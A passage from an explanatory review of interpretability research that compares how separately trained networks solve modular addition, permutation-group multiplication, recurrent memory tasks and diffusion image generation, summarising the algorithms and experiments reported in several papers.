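### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that all these networks do follow one algorithm. The algorithm they described is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

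A wave can supply this kind of clue. With n = 66 and frequency 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so a neuron that follows it responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on, and its response depends only on the remainder after division by 6. With n = 67, which is prime, the wave never repeats exactly within the 67 numbers. But at frequency 11 the numbers 0, 6, 12 and 18 are each only 1/67 of a turn from the last on the circle, so the neuron responds to them almost equally. Mathematicians call a set of numbers with the same remainder a coset, and McCracken and colleagues call a set of near neighbours like this an approximate coset.

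In their approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and adding the scores picks out the one number that belongs to all of them. Each clue is vague, so the network needs several. McCracken and colleagues estimated how many by supposing that the frequencies are random and equally strong. With m frequencies, every wrong answer should score at least δm below the right one, with probability at least ρ, if

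m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For an even chance (ρ = 0.5) of a gap of 0.156m, this simplifies to m > ln n. The formula gives five frequencies for n = 59 and nine for n = 4,999, so the number of frequencies less than doubles when the modulus grows 85-fold. The derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, and the group describes parts of it as heuristic, so the formula is a better guide to how the number of frequencies grows than to its exact value. It also doesn't give a minimum, because a single frequency can solve the task, though the group found such solutions only rarely, at the edge of the training settings they tried.

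In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly in proportion to ln n, both in plain fully connected networks with n up to 4,999 and in transformers with n up to 4,013. To check the shape of individual neurons, they trained about 6,000 networks with n = 59, 500 for each combination of three architectures and four widths. They trained another 5,000 with n = 66, and ten seeds for every combination in a large grid of learning rates and weight decays. A single wave described most first-layer neurons closely. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, the networks still got every sum right for most settings in the grid. Describing the later layers of the transformers also required waves in a + b.

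This work may also explain the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside. A standard plot of embeddings uses the two directions in which they vary most. McCracken and colleagues found that this plot is a circle when both directions belong to the same frequency, and one of the tangled curves when they belong to different frequencies. Many of the "non-circular" networks may therefore contain circles that were hidden because the plots combined directions from different frequencies.

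The unified algorithm proposed by McCracken and colleagues is less specific than the Clock or the Pizza, the two algorithms it covers. They prove that first-layer neurons respond only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that their definition is so broad that any wave would satisfy the theorem. Their empirical finding that thousands of networks use waves at a few frequencies and add up the results is more informative. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. On that view the networks share an algorithm, but we would still have to examine a network to learn whether it multiplies or averages its inputs.

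When n is composite, the frequencies are also no longer interchangeable. For example, when n = 66, relabelling the numbers cannot turn frequency 1 into frequency 11, because only frequency 11 repeats every six numbers. All the architectures favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, but a network often learned only one of these, along with other frequencies that do not give exact cosets.

### A disc in both networks

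The same group then directly challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) looked at the total input to each first-layer neuron before ReLU. They grouped the neurons by frequency and treated each group's activity as a single shape, with one point for each pair of numbers.

They assumed that each neuron receives one wave from each number:

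cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′), where θ_a = 2πfa/n.

The phases φ and φ′ set where the two waves peak. Because a + b = b + a, one might expect a neuron to treat its inputs alike, with φ = φ′. In that case its total input is

(cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ.

Only φ differs between neurons, so every neuron with this frequency is a mixture of the same two quantities, cos θ_a + cos θ_b and sin θ_a + sin θ_b. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs they fill a disc. If the phases are not equal, the neurons mix cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b as four separate quantities. The shape is then a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for a and the other for b. Adding the two numbers' coordinates flattens the torus into the disc.

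Under these assumptions, the Clock's sum of angles cannot appear at this stage, because each neuron is assumed to have one term for a, one for b, and no product of the two. The conclusion therefore depends on the evidence that real neurons have this form. The theorem also requires φ and φ′ to follow the same distribution, and it gives a true disc only if they are exactly equal in every neuron. A small mismatch produces a nearly flat torus.

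Real networks came close to either a disc or a torus. For a group of neurons in Model A, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, as expected for a disc. The same was true of Model B, the original example of a Clock, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had downloaded from the code published with *The Clock and the Pizza*. A plain network that added the two embeddings also had a disc. One that received them concatenated, or side by side, had a torus, with about a quarter of the variation in each of four directions.

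To see whether this was typical, the group trained 703 networks (their appendix gives this figure for each of the four architectures) and recorded which input pair (a, b) activated each neuron most strongly. A neuron with equal phases should respond most to a pair with a = b. In both transformers, the neurons' preferred pairs clustered around a = b, while in the concatenating network they spread over the whole table. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the two transformers were about 0.03 apart, and each was at least 0.17 from the concatenating network. In networks with up to three layers, the group also counted the holes in each shape. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed hollow. The transformers mostly began with a disc and ended with a circle, where each position represents an answer.

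These results undermine the claim that Model B's first layer adds angles while Model A's averages positions, but the two architectures are not identical. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity for every possible combination of inputs and output, the transformers were still 0.775 apart on the same distance measure, although some individual networks overlapped. They concluded from these scores that both transformers are "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with the disc. They also found a few neurons in the ordinary transformer that respond partly to a + b, so its attention does a little of the multiplying.

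*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a companion abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, offers a way to reconcile the findings. Both architectures have Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like combinations in later layers and the final scores. Zhong and colleagues drew much of their evidence from the final scores, where the difference in attention could still appear. The remaining difference is probably one of degree.

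### Why some networks use every frequency

Some networks learn all the available frequencies instead of a handful. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, explained this by the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one. Any network can widen its margin by enlarging its weights, so margins should be compared between networks with equally large weights. They proved that, for one hidden layer, the solution with the widest margin uses every frequency. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that the proof relies on an unusual measure of weight size. It therefore does not carry over directly to ordinary weight decay.

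A simplified version shows why. Let the right answer's total score be 1, divided among the frequencies in any proportions. A full set of evenly spaced cosines adds up to zero, so the scores of the n − 1 wrong answers add up to −1. Their average is −1/(n − 1), so the average gap between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's is n/(n − 1). The smallest gap, called the margin, cannot be larger than this average, and equals it only if all the gaps are equal, which requires equal shares for all the frequencies. With n = 7, the best possible margin is 1.167. Two equal frequencies give 0.8, and a single frequency gives 0.377.

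In this version, frequency sets no longer tie, because there is only one way to use all the frequencies. A preference for wide margins would then lead every seed to the same frequencies, even though the task does not require it.

Whether a network learns every frequency depends on its architecture. McCracken and colleagues found every frequency in networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, in which each number is a list of zeros with a single 1. They found only a handful when they added another hidden layer or let the network learn its own embeddings. They call the reason an open question. Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which learned its embeddings, fits this pattern, with between three and eight frequencies.

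### How the starting weights pick the frequencies

When a run uses only some of the frequencies, the random starting weights determine which ones, according to He et al. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on the whole addition table for n = 23, which has 11 frequencies. By the end of training, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights followed a wave of a single frequency, and all 11 frequencies appeared somewhere in the layer.

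Any list of 23 numbers equals a constant plus 11 waves, so before training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency, each with its own strength and phase. He et al. tracked these waves in a simplified network that squares each neuron's input instead of applying ReLU. Suppose a neuron's incoming wave has frequency f and phase φ. The two inputs add up to 2 cos(πf(a − b)/n) · cos(πf(a + b)/n + φ), and squaring this produces a wave in a + b with phase 2φ. The neuron therefore supports the right answer only if its outgoing wave also has phase 2φ.

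The outgoing phase, ψ, starts out random. A wave grows at a rate proportional to cos(2φ − ψ), so one that starts well aligned grows quickly, while a badly aligned one has to rotate into place first. Stronger waves also grow faster, so a small lead becomes a large one. He and colleagues call this a lottery, in which each frequency's ticket is its initial strength and alignment. They proved that a frequency that starts both strongest and best aligned outgrows the others exponentially and comes to dominate the neuron. The proof assumes very small starting weights, so that neurons barely affect one another early in training.

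The seed therefore determines each neuron's frequency, but these random differences average out in a wide layer. If each of 512 neurons had one of 11 frequencies, assigned independently and with equal probability, the chance of any frequency being missing would be less than one in 10²⁰. With 20 neurons, one or two would usually be missing. Two wide networks can thus have the same full set of frequencies even if neuron 7 has a different frequency in each.

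Squaring has the same weakness as the Pizza algorithm, because the neuron's signal shrinks when a and b are far apart on its circle. Even a network with every frequency and evenly spread phases has false peaks at twice each input, as He and colleagues showed. For 3 + 5 with n = 7, these are at 6 and 3 (10 mod 7). The right answer still scores highest, but in the formula used for the table above, its margin falls from 3.5 to 0.875.

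Their ReLU network appears to rely on a similar mechanism. When they replaced ReLU after training with the absolute value, square or fourth power of the input, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they used the cube or passed the input through unchanged, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing. The three functions that worked give the same output for an input and its negative. ReLU partly shares this property, since it is half the input plus half its absolute value.

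### The learning rule and the size of the circuit

All of this assumes that training produces waves. When the training set contains only part of the table, the task is no longer well-posed for the missing sums. He et al. trained a network on 75% of the table with strong weight decay. The network first fitted the training sums with a messy mixture of frequencies and got the missing sums wrong, except those that swapped the inputs of a training sum. Weight decay then removed the weaker waves in each neuron, and accuracy on the missing sums rose, so the final solution differed from the one the network had when it first reached perfect training accuracy.

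In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues tested whether the learning rule also matters. They used n = 31 and withheld 40% of the table. Under several rules, including one that keeps only the sign of each gradient, networks fitted the training sums but stayed near zero accuracy on the withheld sums for 15,000 passes through the data. Under every rule that led to generalisation, networks learned the same wave-based computation rather than the Pizza. This agrees with the torus result, because these networks received their inputs side by side.

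The number of neurons involved still varied with the training method. Under Adam, a standard optimiser, the first hidden layer had the equivalent of about 154 equally active neurons out of 256. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, the figure rose to 254. The figure changed little from seed to seed. Average accuracy on the withheld sums was 99.8% with Adam and 97.6% with the rescaled gradients.

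Networks that share an algorithm can therefore behave differently after they are altered. The compact circuits kept more than 90% accuracy after losing the 62% of neurons with the smallest outgoing weights, whereas the spread-out ones could lose only 20% before falling below that level. When neurons were removed at random, the spread-out circuits held up better. The compact ones also learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,540 for the spread-out ones and 1,410 for new networks, largely because they had unused neurons available for the new task.

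### What changes with the seed

Successful runs are most alike in their answers. Two networks that get all n² sums right give the same answer to every sum, whatever their seeds or architectures. Their confidence can still differ, because a Pizza-like network gives the right answer a lower score when a and b are far apart on its circles.

Networks trained on modular addition share an algorithm at the level of detail that McCracken and colleagues use. They place numbers on circles, get imprecise information about the answer at each frequency, and add that information together. How much they multiply and how much they average depends on the architecture, and no experiment described here shows that changing only the seed switches a network between a clear Clock and a clear Pizza. This is what Chughtai and colleagues call weak universality.

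Whether separately trained networks have similar representations depends on the measure. The shape, a disc or a torus, is largely the same across seeds within an architecture, but CKA scores can still be low. In a network that places numbers on circles of equal size, the dot product between the embeddings of a and a′ is a sum of cosines, one for each frequency, and cosines of different frequencies are uncorrelated. The CKA score of two networks with four frequencies each is therefore the fraction of frequencies they share, which is 0.25 if they share one and 0 if they share none. If each seed picked four of the 29 frequencies for n = 59 at random, the average score would be about 0.14. A researcher who relied on CKA would then conclude that two networks running the same algorithm had almost nothing in common.

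The weights vary most between runs. A neuron with frequency 17 has no counterpart in a network that never learned that frequency, so networks with different frequencies can't be fully matched neuron by neuron. Wide networks that use every frequency should match better. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, each frequency gets about 46 neurons, whose phases average 8° apart, so most neurons should have a close match in another run. But the number of neurons per frequency would still differ between runs. One network might have 50 neurons for a frequency and another 43, which would leave seven unpaired. Li and colleagues suspected a similar mismatch in the number of face detectors in their image classifiers.

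## Do other tasks with exact answers also have one learned solution?

Modular addition is an unusually tidy task, so the agreement between its networks might not extend to other problems. Researchers have run similar comparisons on two wider families of exact tasks. The first replaces the numbers on the clock face with other things that combine by fixed rules, such as ways of shuffling a list. Networks that learn to combine shuffles are more alike than the first published explanations suggested. In the second family, a network must read a sequence step by step and remember part of it. These networks sometimes solve the same problem in quite different ways.

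### Shuffling five cards

A permutation of five cards in a row is an instruction for rearranging them, such as "swap the first two". There are 120 permutations, including the one that leaves every card in place. Carrying out two in turn always has the same effect as one of the 120, and each permutation has one that undoes it. Mathematicians call a collection with these properties a group, and they call this one S₅.

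The numbers modulo n also form a group under addition, but the order in which they are added doesn't matter, whereas the order of shuffles does. For example, if three cards read ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, but swapping the last two and then the first two gives CAB.

The network receives two permutations, a and b, and has to output ab, the permutation that has the same effect as applying b and then a. S₅ has 14,400 such pairs, each with exactly one right answer.

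### An explanation based on matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve this task by multiplying matrices. In mathematics, a representation of the group assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. This differs from a network's internal representation of an input. An irreducible representation cannot be split into smaller ones. S₅ has seven of these, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. In modular addition, each frequency corresponds to an irreducible representation made of rotation matrices, so adding angles on a circle is a special case of the same method.

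Write ρ(a) for the matrix of a, and c⁻¹ for the permutation that undoes c. The proposed algorithm multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b), then gives each candidate answer c the score

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the three permutations cancel out and the trace is as large as it can be. In one of the size-4 representations, known as the standard representation, the score equals the number of cards that c puts in the correct place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, an answer with two cards the wrong way round scores 2, and an answer with every card misplaced scores −1.

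In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, 119 of the 128 hidden neurons were used for the standard representation and seven for the sign representation, which records only whether a permutation is made of an odd or even number of swaps. The last two neurons were never active. Together, the two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting the part of the hidden activity that matched the standard representation of the product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from guessing evenly among the 120 answers.

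The choice of representations varied with the seed. Across 50 runs on S₅, most networks used two representations, typically the standard and the sign, but some used more. None used the representation of size 6. The networks consistently learned the sign representation first, but they did not learn the others in strict order of size. *Math for AI safety*, a survey from 2026, still describes the choice as one that researchers discover only after training.

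S₅ has two irreducible representations of size 4, called standard and standard-sign, and networks learned standard much more often. Chughtai and colleagues had expected the choice between them to be arbitrary. If anything, standard-sign should have had the advantage, because it performs better for weights of the same overall size.

### An explanation based on cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task but reached a different conclusion. Except for the sign representation, they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices. Most neurons responded to cosets, which here are sets of permutations such as the 24 that move the last card to the front.

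A neuron can detect without multiplication whether two shuffles move the last card to the front. This happens only if the first shuffle moves the last card to the position from which the second shuffle takes the new front card. The first shuffle adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's input, depending on whether the last card moves to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether the new front card comes from position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The two numbers add up to zero only when the positions match.

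Suppose the last card moves to position 2, which contributes −2. If the second shuffle brings forward the card in position 1, it contributes 4, so the total is 2. The neuron is then active, which rules out the last card being at the front. If the second shuffle brings forward the card in position 4, the total is −4, which ReLU turns into 0, the same result as for a match. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active in these cases. A network that tests all 25 combinations of starting and finishing positions can identify the whole permutation by elimination.

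Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks trained on S₅. Reversing the sign of the numbers from one shuffle cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 0%, while reversing the signs for both shuffles left it at 100%. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which computes what the two neurons compute together, the networks remained perfectly accurate and their loss fell. They argued that the matrix explanation does not predict this improvement.

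However, the output scores cannot settle the dispute. In the coset account, a candidate's score reflects how many cosets it shares with the right answer. For the card-position cosets, that number is how many cards the candidate puts in the correct place, which equals the trace in the standard representation plus one.

The two explanations also give different counts of the solutions the networks found. Stander and colleagues saw neurons tuned to the cosets of the same subgroup (a smaller group inside S₅) in many runs. These neurons matched one irreducible representation in some runs and another in others. These runs had learned different circuits according to the matrix explanation, but the same circuit according to the coset explanation.

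### Combining the two explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each account had captured part of the same structure. The structure is easiest to picture with four cards, each assigned to a corner of a regular tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces. Every permutation of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners onto one another. The matrices for these movements form an irreducible representation, and the permutations that move one particular corner to another particular corner form a coset.

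Any direction through the tetrahedron gives each corner a height, measured along that direction. Wu and colleagues found that a typical neuron's input is the height of one corner after the first permutation has moved it, minus the height of another corner moved according to the second. For five cards, the shape has five corners and is four-dimensional, which is why the standard representation has matrices of size 4. The numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 in the card example are one possible set of heights.

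Neither earlier account explains these numbers by itself. The coset account would work with any five different numbers, so it doesn't explain why these add up to zero, as heights measured from the centre of the shape must. The matrix account implies that they add up to zero, but it doesn't specify which of the many possible combinations of matrix entries a neuron uses. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to one of its inputs must have the form they found if it fits both accounts.

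Their explanation also accounts for the puzzle about the two size-4 representations. A complete circuit needs at least one neuron for every pair of corners. The standard representation has a shape with five corners, so it needs 25 neurons. The smallest suitable shape for standard-sign has ten corners, so it needs 100, which would use up most of a 128-neuron layer. Wu and colleagues found that networks most often learn the representations with the fewest corners, and so the fewest neurons needed, although the seed still affects which ones they learn.

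To find out how much of a network their explanation covered, the researchers wrote a program that uses the explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The program builds an idealised copy of a trained network, making the copy follow the explanation exactly. In this copy, the gap between the right answer's score and the runner-up's is the same for every pair of permutations, so the program measures it only once. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the copy's. If the difference is too small to close the gap, the real network must also be right.

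Wu and colleagues ran the program on 100 networks trained on S₅, all of which were perfectly or almost perfectly accurate when tested on every pair. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and nothing for roughly half, and it took about a third as long as testing every pair. A similar program based only on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network, although Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of the coset explanation into a program may be too pessimistic.

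Many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. In some, different neurons measured height along different directions. These networks tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training left them in a poor local minimum. In others, some pairs of corners had no neuron. Yet all 100 networks had the features that the matrix and coset explanations describe, so researchers could see the remaining differences only once they had a more precise explanation.

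The dispute makes it harder to judge reports that separately trained networks use different algorithms. Two teams trained nearly identical networks and described two different algorithms, each supported by experiments. If they had been looking for effects of seed or architecture, they could easily have attributed the disagreement to those. Even targeted experiments may not help much. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and found effects in the same direction as the original ones. The argument over the Clock and Pizza algorithms followed a similar course.

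### Networks that read sequences

A recurrent network carries its internal activity forward from each step of a sequence to the next. In a simple version, the activity at step t is

h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b),

where x(t) is the current input, W and U are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh squeezes each number into the range between −1 and 1. Researchers call the way the activity changes over time the network's dynamics.

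In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks. In the flip-flop task, each of several channels occasionally carries a 1 or a −1, and the network must continuously output the latest value from each channel. In delayed discrimination, the network receives two pulses, 5 to 20 steps apart, and must indicate which was larger. The other two tasks are producing a sine wave of a given frequency and tracking a position from a series of speeds and directions. For each version of a task, the group trained 50 networks from different starting weights and stopped training each one soon after it reached a fixed error.

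They compared the networks at three levels:

- **Behaviour.** They tested the networks on sequences twice as long as those in training (or with twice the delay, for delayed discrimination) and measured how much the error varied between networks.
- **Dynamics.** For each network, they fitted a matrix that predicts the next state of its activity from recent ones. They then measured how different two networks' matrices were after the best possible rotation or reflection.
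- **Weights.** They measured the distance between two networks' recurrent weights, W, after putting the neurons into the best-matching order.

Four kinds of change affected how similar the networks were:

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Error on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
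| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring simpler weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

### Similar dynamics from different weights

Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike, a result that Yamins and Nayebi cite. They made the tasks harder by adding channels, so that a flip-flop network might have to remember 32 values instead of three. In delayed discrimination, they also tried lengthening the delay and requiring the network to report the size of the difference between the pulses. Each change had the same effect. The results for dynamics support the contravariance principle, which predicts that harder tasks have fewer good solutions, but the results for weights go against it.

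Feature learning partly explains this. A network can solve an easy task by making small adjustments to the random features it starts with, but a harder task may require training to reshape those features. Huang and colleagues confirmed that harder tasks moved the weights further from their starting values. They then varied the strength of feature learning directly, using a setting that controls how much training changes a network's internal features. Stronger feature learning again made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike. The runs moved towards the same way of processing the sequence, but their weights moved further from their separate starting values.

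Some of the difference in weights may not affect what the networks compute. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of a neuron's activity and adjusting the signs of its connections to match leaves every output unchanged. This is a symmetry, like swapping two neurons. The measure of dynamics ignores it because a sign reversal is a kind of reflection, but the measure of weights allows only for reordering, so it would give a nonzero distance between two networks that differ only in these signs. That distance also grows if all the weights get larger, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean that the networks' wiring has become less similar.

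The measure also makes the effect of network size hard to interpret. To compare networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divided the distance by the number of weights. If the typical difference between two matched weights stayed the same, doubling the number of neurons would double the distance but quadruple the number of weights, which would halve the score. Larger networks could therefore look more alike by this measure without converging. The similarity of their dynamics is better evidence, especially since the group held the strength of feature learning constant. Otherwise, larger networks often change their features less during training, which can make their dynamics more varied.

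### Longer sequences

On sequences longer than those in training, networks with more similar dynamics didn't always agree more. Errors varied less between networks when the task was harder, as one would expect if the networks processed the sequences in more similar ways. Stronger feature learning made the errors vary more, even though it made the dynamics on the training task more alike. Huang and colleagues suspect that networks with stronger feature learning fitted the training sequences too closely, since their average error on longer sequences also rose.

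The behavioural measure is also fairly coarse because it compares the size of the networks' errors, not their outputs, so two networks could score the same while making different mistakes. It still shows that low error on the training sequences doesn't determine how well a network handles longer ones. If longer sequences matter, these tasks are not well-posed, even though every sequence has a correct answer.

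The changes that made the networks' dynamics more alike did not consistently make their internal representations more alike. Huang and colleagues compared these representations as separate snapshots of activity, ignoring the order of the snapshots. Two recurrent networks can pass through differently arranged states and still move between them in similar ways.

### Five ways to add up to a multiple of three

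Huang and colleagues measured how similar networks were, but recurrent networks can also learn different kinds of solution. In *Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic*, Murray (2023) trained 90 recurrent networks to report whether the sum of three numbers was a multiple of three. Each number was 0, 1 or 2, and the networks received them one at a time at irregular intervals.

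Some networks learned what neuroscientists call a phase code. Their activity kept moving around a loop, even without input. Each number shifted the activity forwards or backwards along the loop by nearly the same amount no matter when it arrived. By the end of the sequence, the activity was in one of three regions, depending on the remainder when the sum was divided by three.

Other networks solved the problem differently. One had six resting states arranged in a hexagon, and each number moved the network's activity around the hexagon like the hand of a clock. Another had a grid of resting states. A third oscillated rapidly in a star-shaped pattern and finished in one of nine regions instead of three. A fourth arranged its states along a line, and each number pushed the activity further along it.

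The line is a surprising way to do modular arithmetic because it never wraps round. It can work here because the three numbers sum to at most 6, so a network can add them up and output "yes" when the total is 0, 3 or 6. A fourth number could raise the total to 8, which is higher than any total in the training data. A network that used a loop could keep going round for these higher totals. The two solutions therefore work equally well on the training task but might give different answers on longer sequences.

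These results don't show how much of the variety comes from the seed. Murray trained five networks for each of 18 combinations of activation function, rate at which activity faded, and noise level. The differences between the examples could come as much from those settings as from the random starting weights. Murray also does not give the share of runs that learned a phase code.

The task may have allowed more solutions because it is simple, as the contravariance principle would suggest, and Murray notes that versions with a larger modulus might allow fewer. But simplicity can't be the whole explanation. Murray points out that earlier researchers found much more uniform solutions to the three-channel flip-flop, which is arguably even simpler, and leaves open why the two tasks differ.

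### Why an exact answer is not enough

In the flip-flop task, each input sequence has one correct output whether there are three channels or 32, yet separately trained networks have more similar dynamics with 32. Huang and colleagues also made networks more or less alike without altering the task, by changing their size, the penalties used in training or the strength of feature learning. Having an exact answer therefore doesn't determine how far networks converge internally.

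The group-operation networks support the same conclusion with the opposite kind of evidence. They have much more in common than they need to produce a correct table of answers, partly because some circuits need far fewer neurons than others.

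## Why do separately trained diffusion models draw the same picture?

Researchers have repeatedly found that separately trained diffusion models, the dominant kind of image generator, draw almost the same picture when they start from the same random noise. In some experiments, the two models had not even trained on the same photographs. This agreement is surprising because, unlike the tasks discussed so far, a request for a picture of a face has no exact answer, and countless pictures would do.

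### From noise to a picture

To train a diffusion model, a computer treats a photograph as a list of pixel values, x, and adds noise to it:

y = x + σz.

Here z is a list of independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ is the noise level. The network predicts x from y, with squared error as its loss. Training repeats this for many photographs and noise levels, from faint grain to noise that hides the photograph completely.

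Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image y, so the network can't recover x exactly. Its best prediction is the conditional mean, as it was for the house prices earlier. Here that is the average of all possible clean images, weighted by how probable each one is given y. At a high noise level this average is a blur, and at a low one it is close to the original photograph. The ideal denoiser, written D(y, σ), outputs this average.

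The denoiser also gives the score, which is the direction in which the probability of a noisy image rises fastest. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, prove the identity that connects the two:

∇ log p(y; σ) = (D(y, σ) − y)/σ²,

where p(y; σ) is the probability distribution of noisy images at that noise level. A network that has learned to remove noise has therefore learned the score as well.

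To draw a new picture, the computer starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level gradually. Removing all the noise in one step would produce only the blur. Instead, the computer moves the image slightly towards the denoiser's prediction, runs the denoiser again on the result, and continues until no noise is left. In the version that adds no further randomness, the image follows the equation

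dx/dσ = −σ ∇ log p(x; σ) = (x − D(x, σ))/σ.

Each time the noise level falls by 1%, the image moves 1% of the way towards the current prediction.

### One picture for each starting noise

The distribution of photographs determines the ideal denoiser, which determines the score, which in turn determines the path from any given starting noise. Two networks that had both learned the ideal denoiser would therefore draw the same picture from the same starting noise, pixel for pixel, even if one were a convolutional network and the other a transformer.

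When the data follow a bell curve, the path has an exact formula, which Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, use as the basis of their theory. Take a single direction in which images vary, such as overall brightness, and suppose its values have mean 0 and variance λ. The ideal denoiser multiplies a noisy value by λ/(λ + σ²), and the final value is

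x(final) = x(start) · √(λ/(λ + σ(start)²)).

Suppose the noise level and the value both start at 80, and λ = 4.0. The first prediction is 0.05, which is almost the mean. When the noise level reaches 2, the value is 2.83 and the prediction is 1.41. The value ends at 2.00.

A second model, trained on data with a variance of 4.2, would take the same starting value to 2.05. The variance is 5% larger, but the output is only about 2.5% larger because it scales with the square root of the variance. Random halves of a large collection would differ by less. With 30,000 images in each half, the two variances would typically differ by about 1%, and the outputs by about 0.5%.

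### Generators whose noise can be rotated

Two older kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs), lack this property. A GAN learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A VAE learns to compress images into short lists of numbers and rebuild them. Both produce a new image by feeding a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, through a learned function.

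Suppose a GAN has two latent numbers, and the first controls the age of a face while the second controls the lighting. Another GAN might use the first for lighting and the second for age. Both generate the same range of faces equally often, so the training objective doesn't favor either one, but the same latent vector produces different faces. Wang and colleagues explain that any rotation of the latent space has this effect, because the latent numbers are drawn independently from the same bell curve and their joint distribution doesn't change when rotated.

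A diffusion model has to remove the particular noise that the computer added to the picture. That noise has the same coordinates as the picture, one number for each pixel value, so a denoiser that rotated its input first would subtract the wrong noise and have a higher loss.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared two GAN designs trained on CIFAR-10 and two VAE designs trained on handwritten digits. Neither pair agreed as diffusion models do. The researchers inferred that GANs and VAEs fail to capture the underlying distribution of images. That may be true, but the result doesn't establish it, because two GANs that captured the distribution perfectly could disagree just as much. The difference between the latent spaces is also partly superficial. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which GANs trained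 on faces had fairly similar latent directions for features such as head angle, once researchers had chosen the axes consistently.

### Different networks, same photographs

The simplest test is to train the same design several times. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) reports such a test on CIFAR-10, in which many independently trained models often produced visually indistinguishable pictures when they drew with the same random numbers.

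Zhang and colleagues also compared diffusion models with different designs. They gave the same 10,000 noise images to seven models trained on CIFAR-10, and used a neural network built to detect copied images to measure how similar the resulting pictures were. Their reproducibility score is the share of noise images for which two models' pictures have a similarity above 0.6. According to earlier work they cite, even 0.4 indicates a strong visual resemblance.

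The least similar pair of models scored about 0.7. The seven models included U-Nets, a convolutional design common in diffusion models, and a transformer. They also differed in their training losses, how they added noise to images, and the numerical method for following the path. On a simpler measure, at least 68% of image pairs had pixels that differed by less than 15 on average, on a scale of 0 to 255. In a wider comparison, similar architectures scored higher, so architecture still had some effect on the pictures.

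The group then varied the size of the training set and found two ranges in which models agreed. Large networks trained on few images agreed because they all reproduced the same training images. As the training set grew, agreement fell, then rose again once the models began to produce images not in the training set. Zhang and colleagues call the two ranges the memorisation regime and the generalisation regime.

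### Different photographs of the same kind

Agreement in the memorisation regime should disappear if two models have different images to memorise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. After removing duplicates, they trained pairs of U-Nets on non-overlapping sets of 1 to 100,000 images each.

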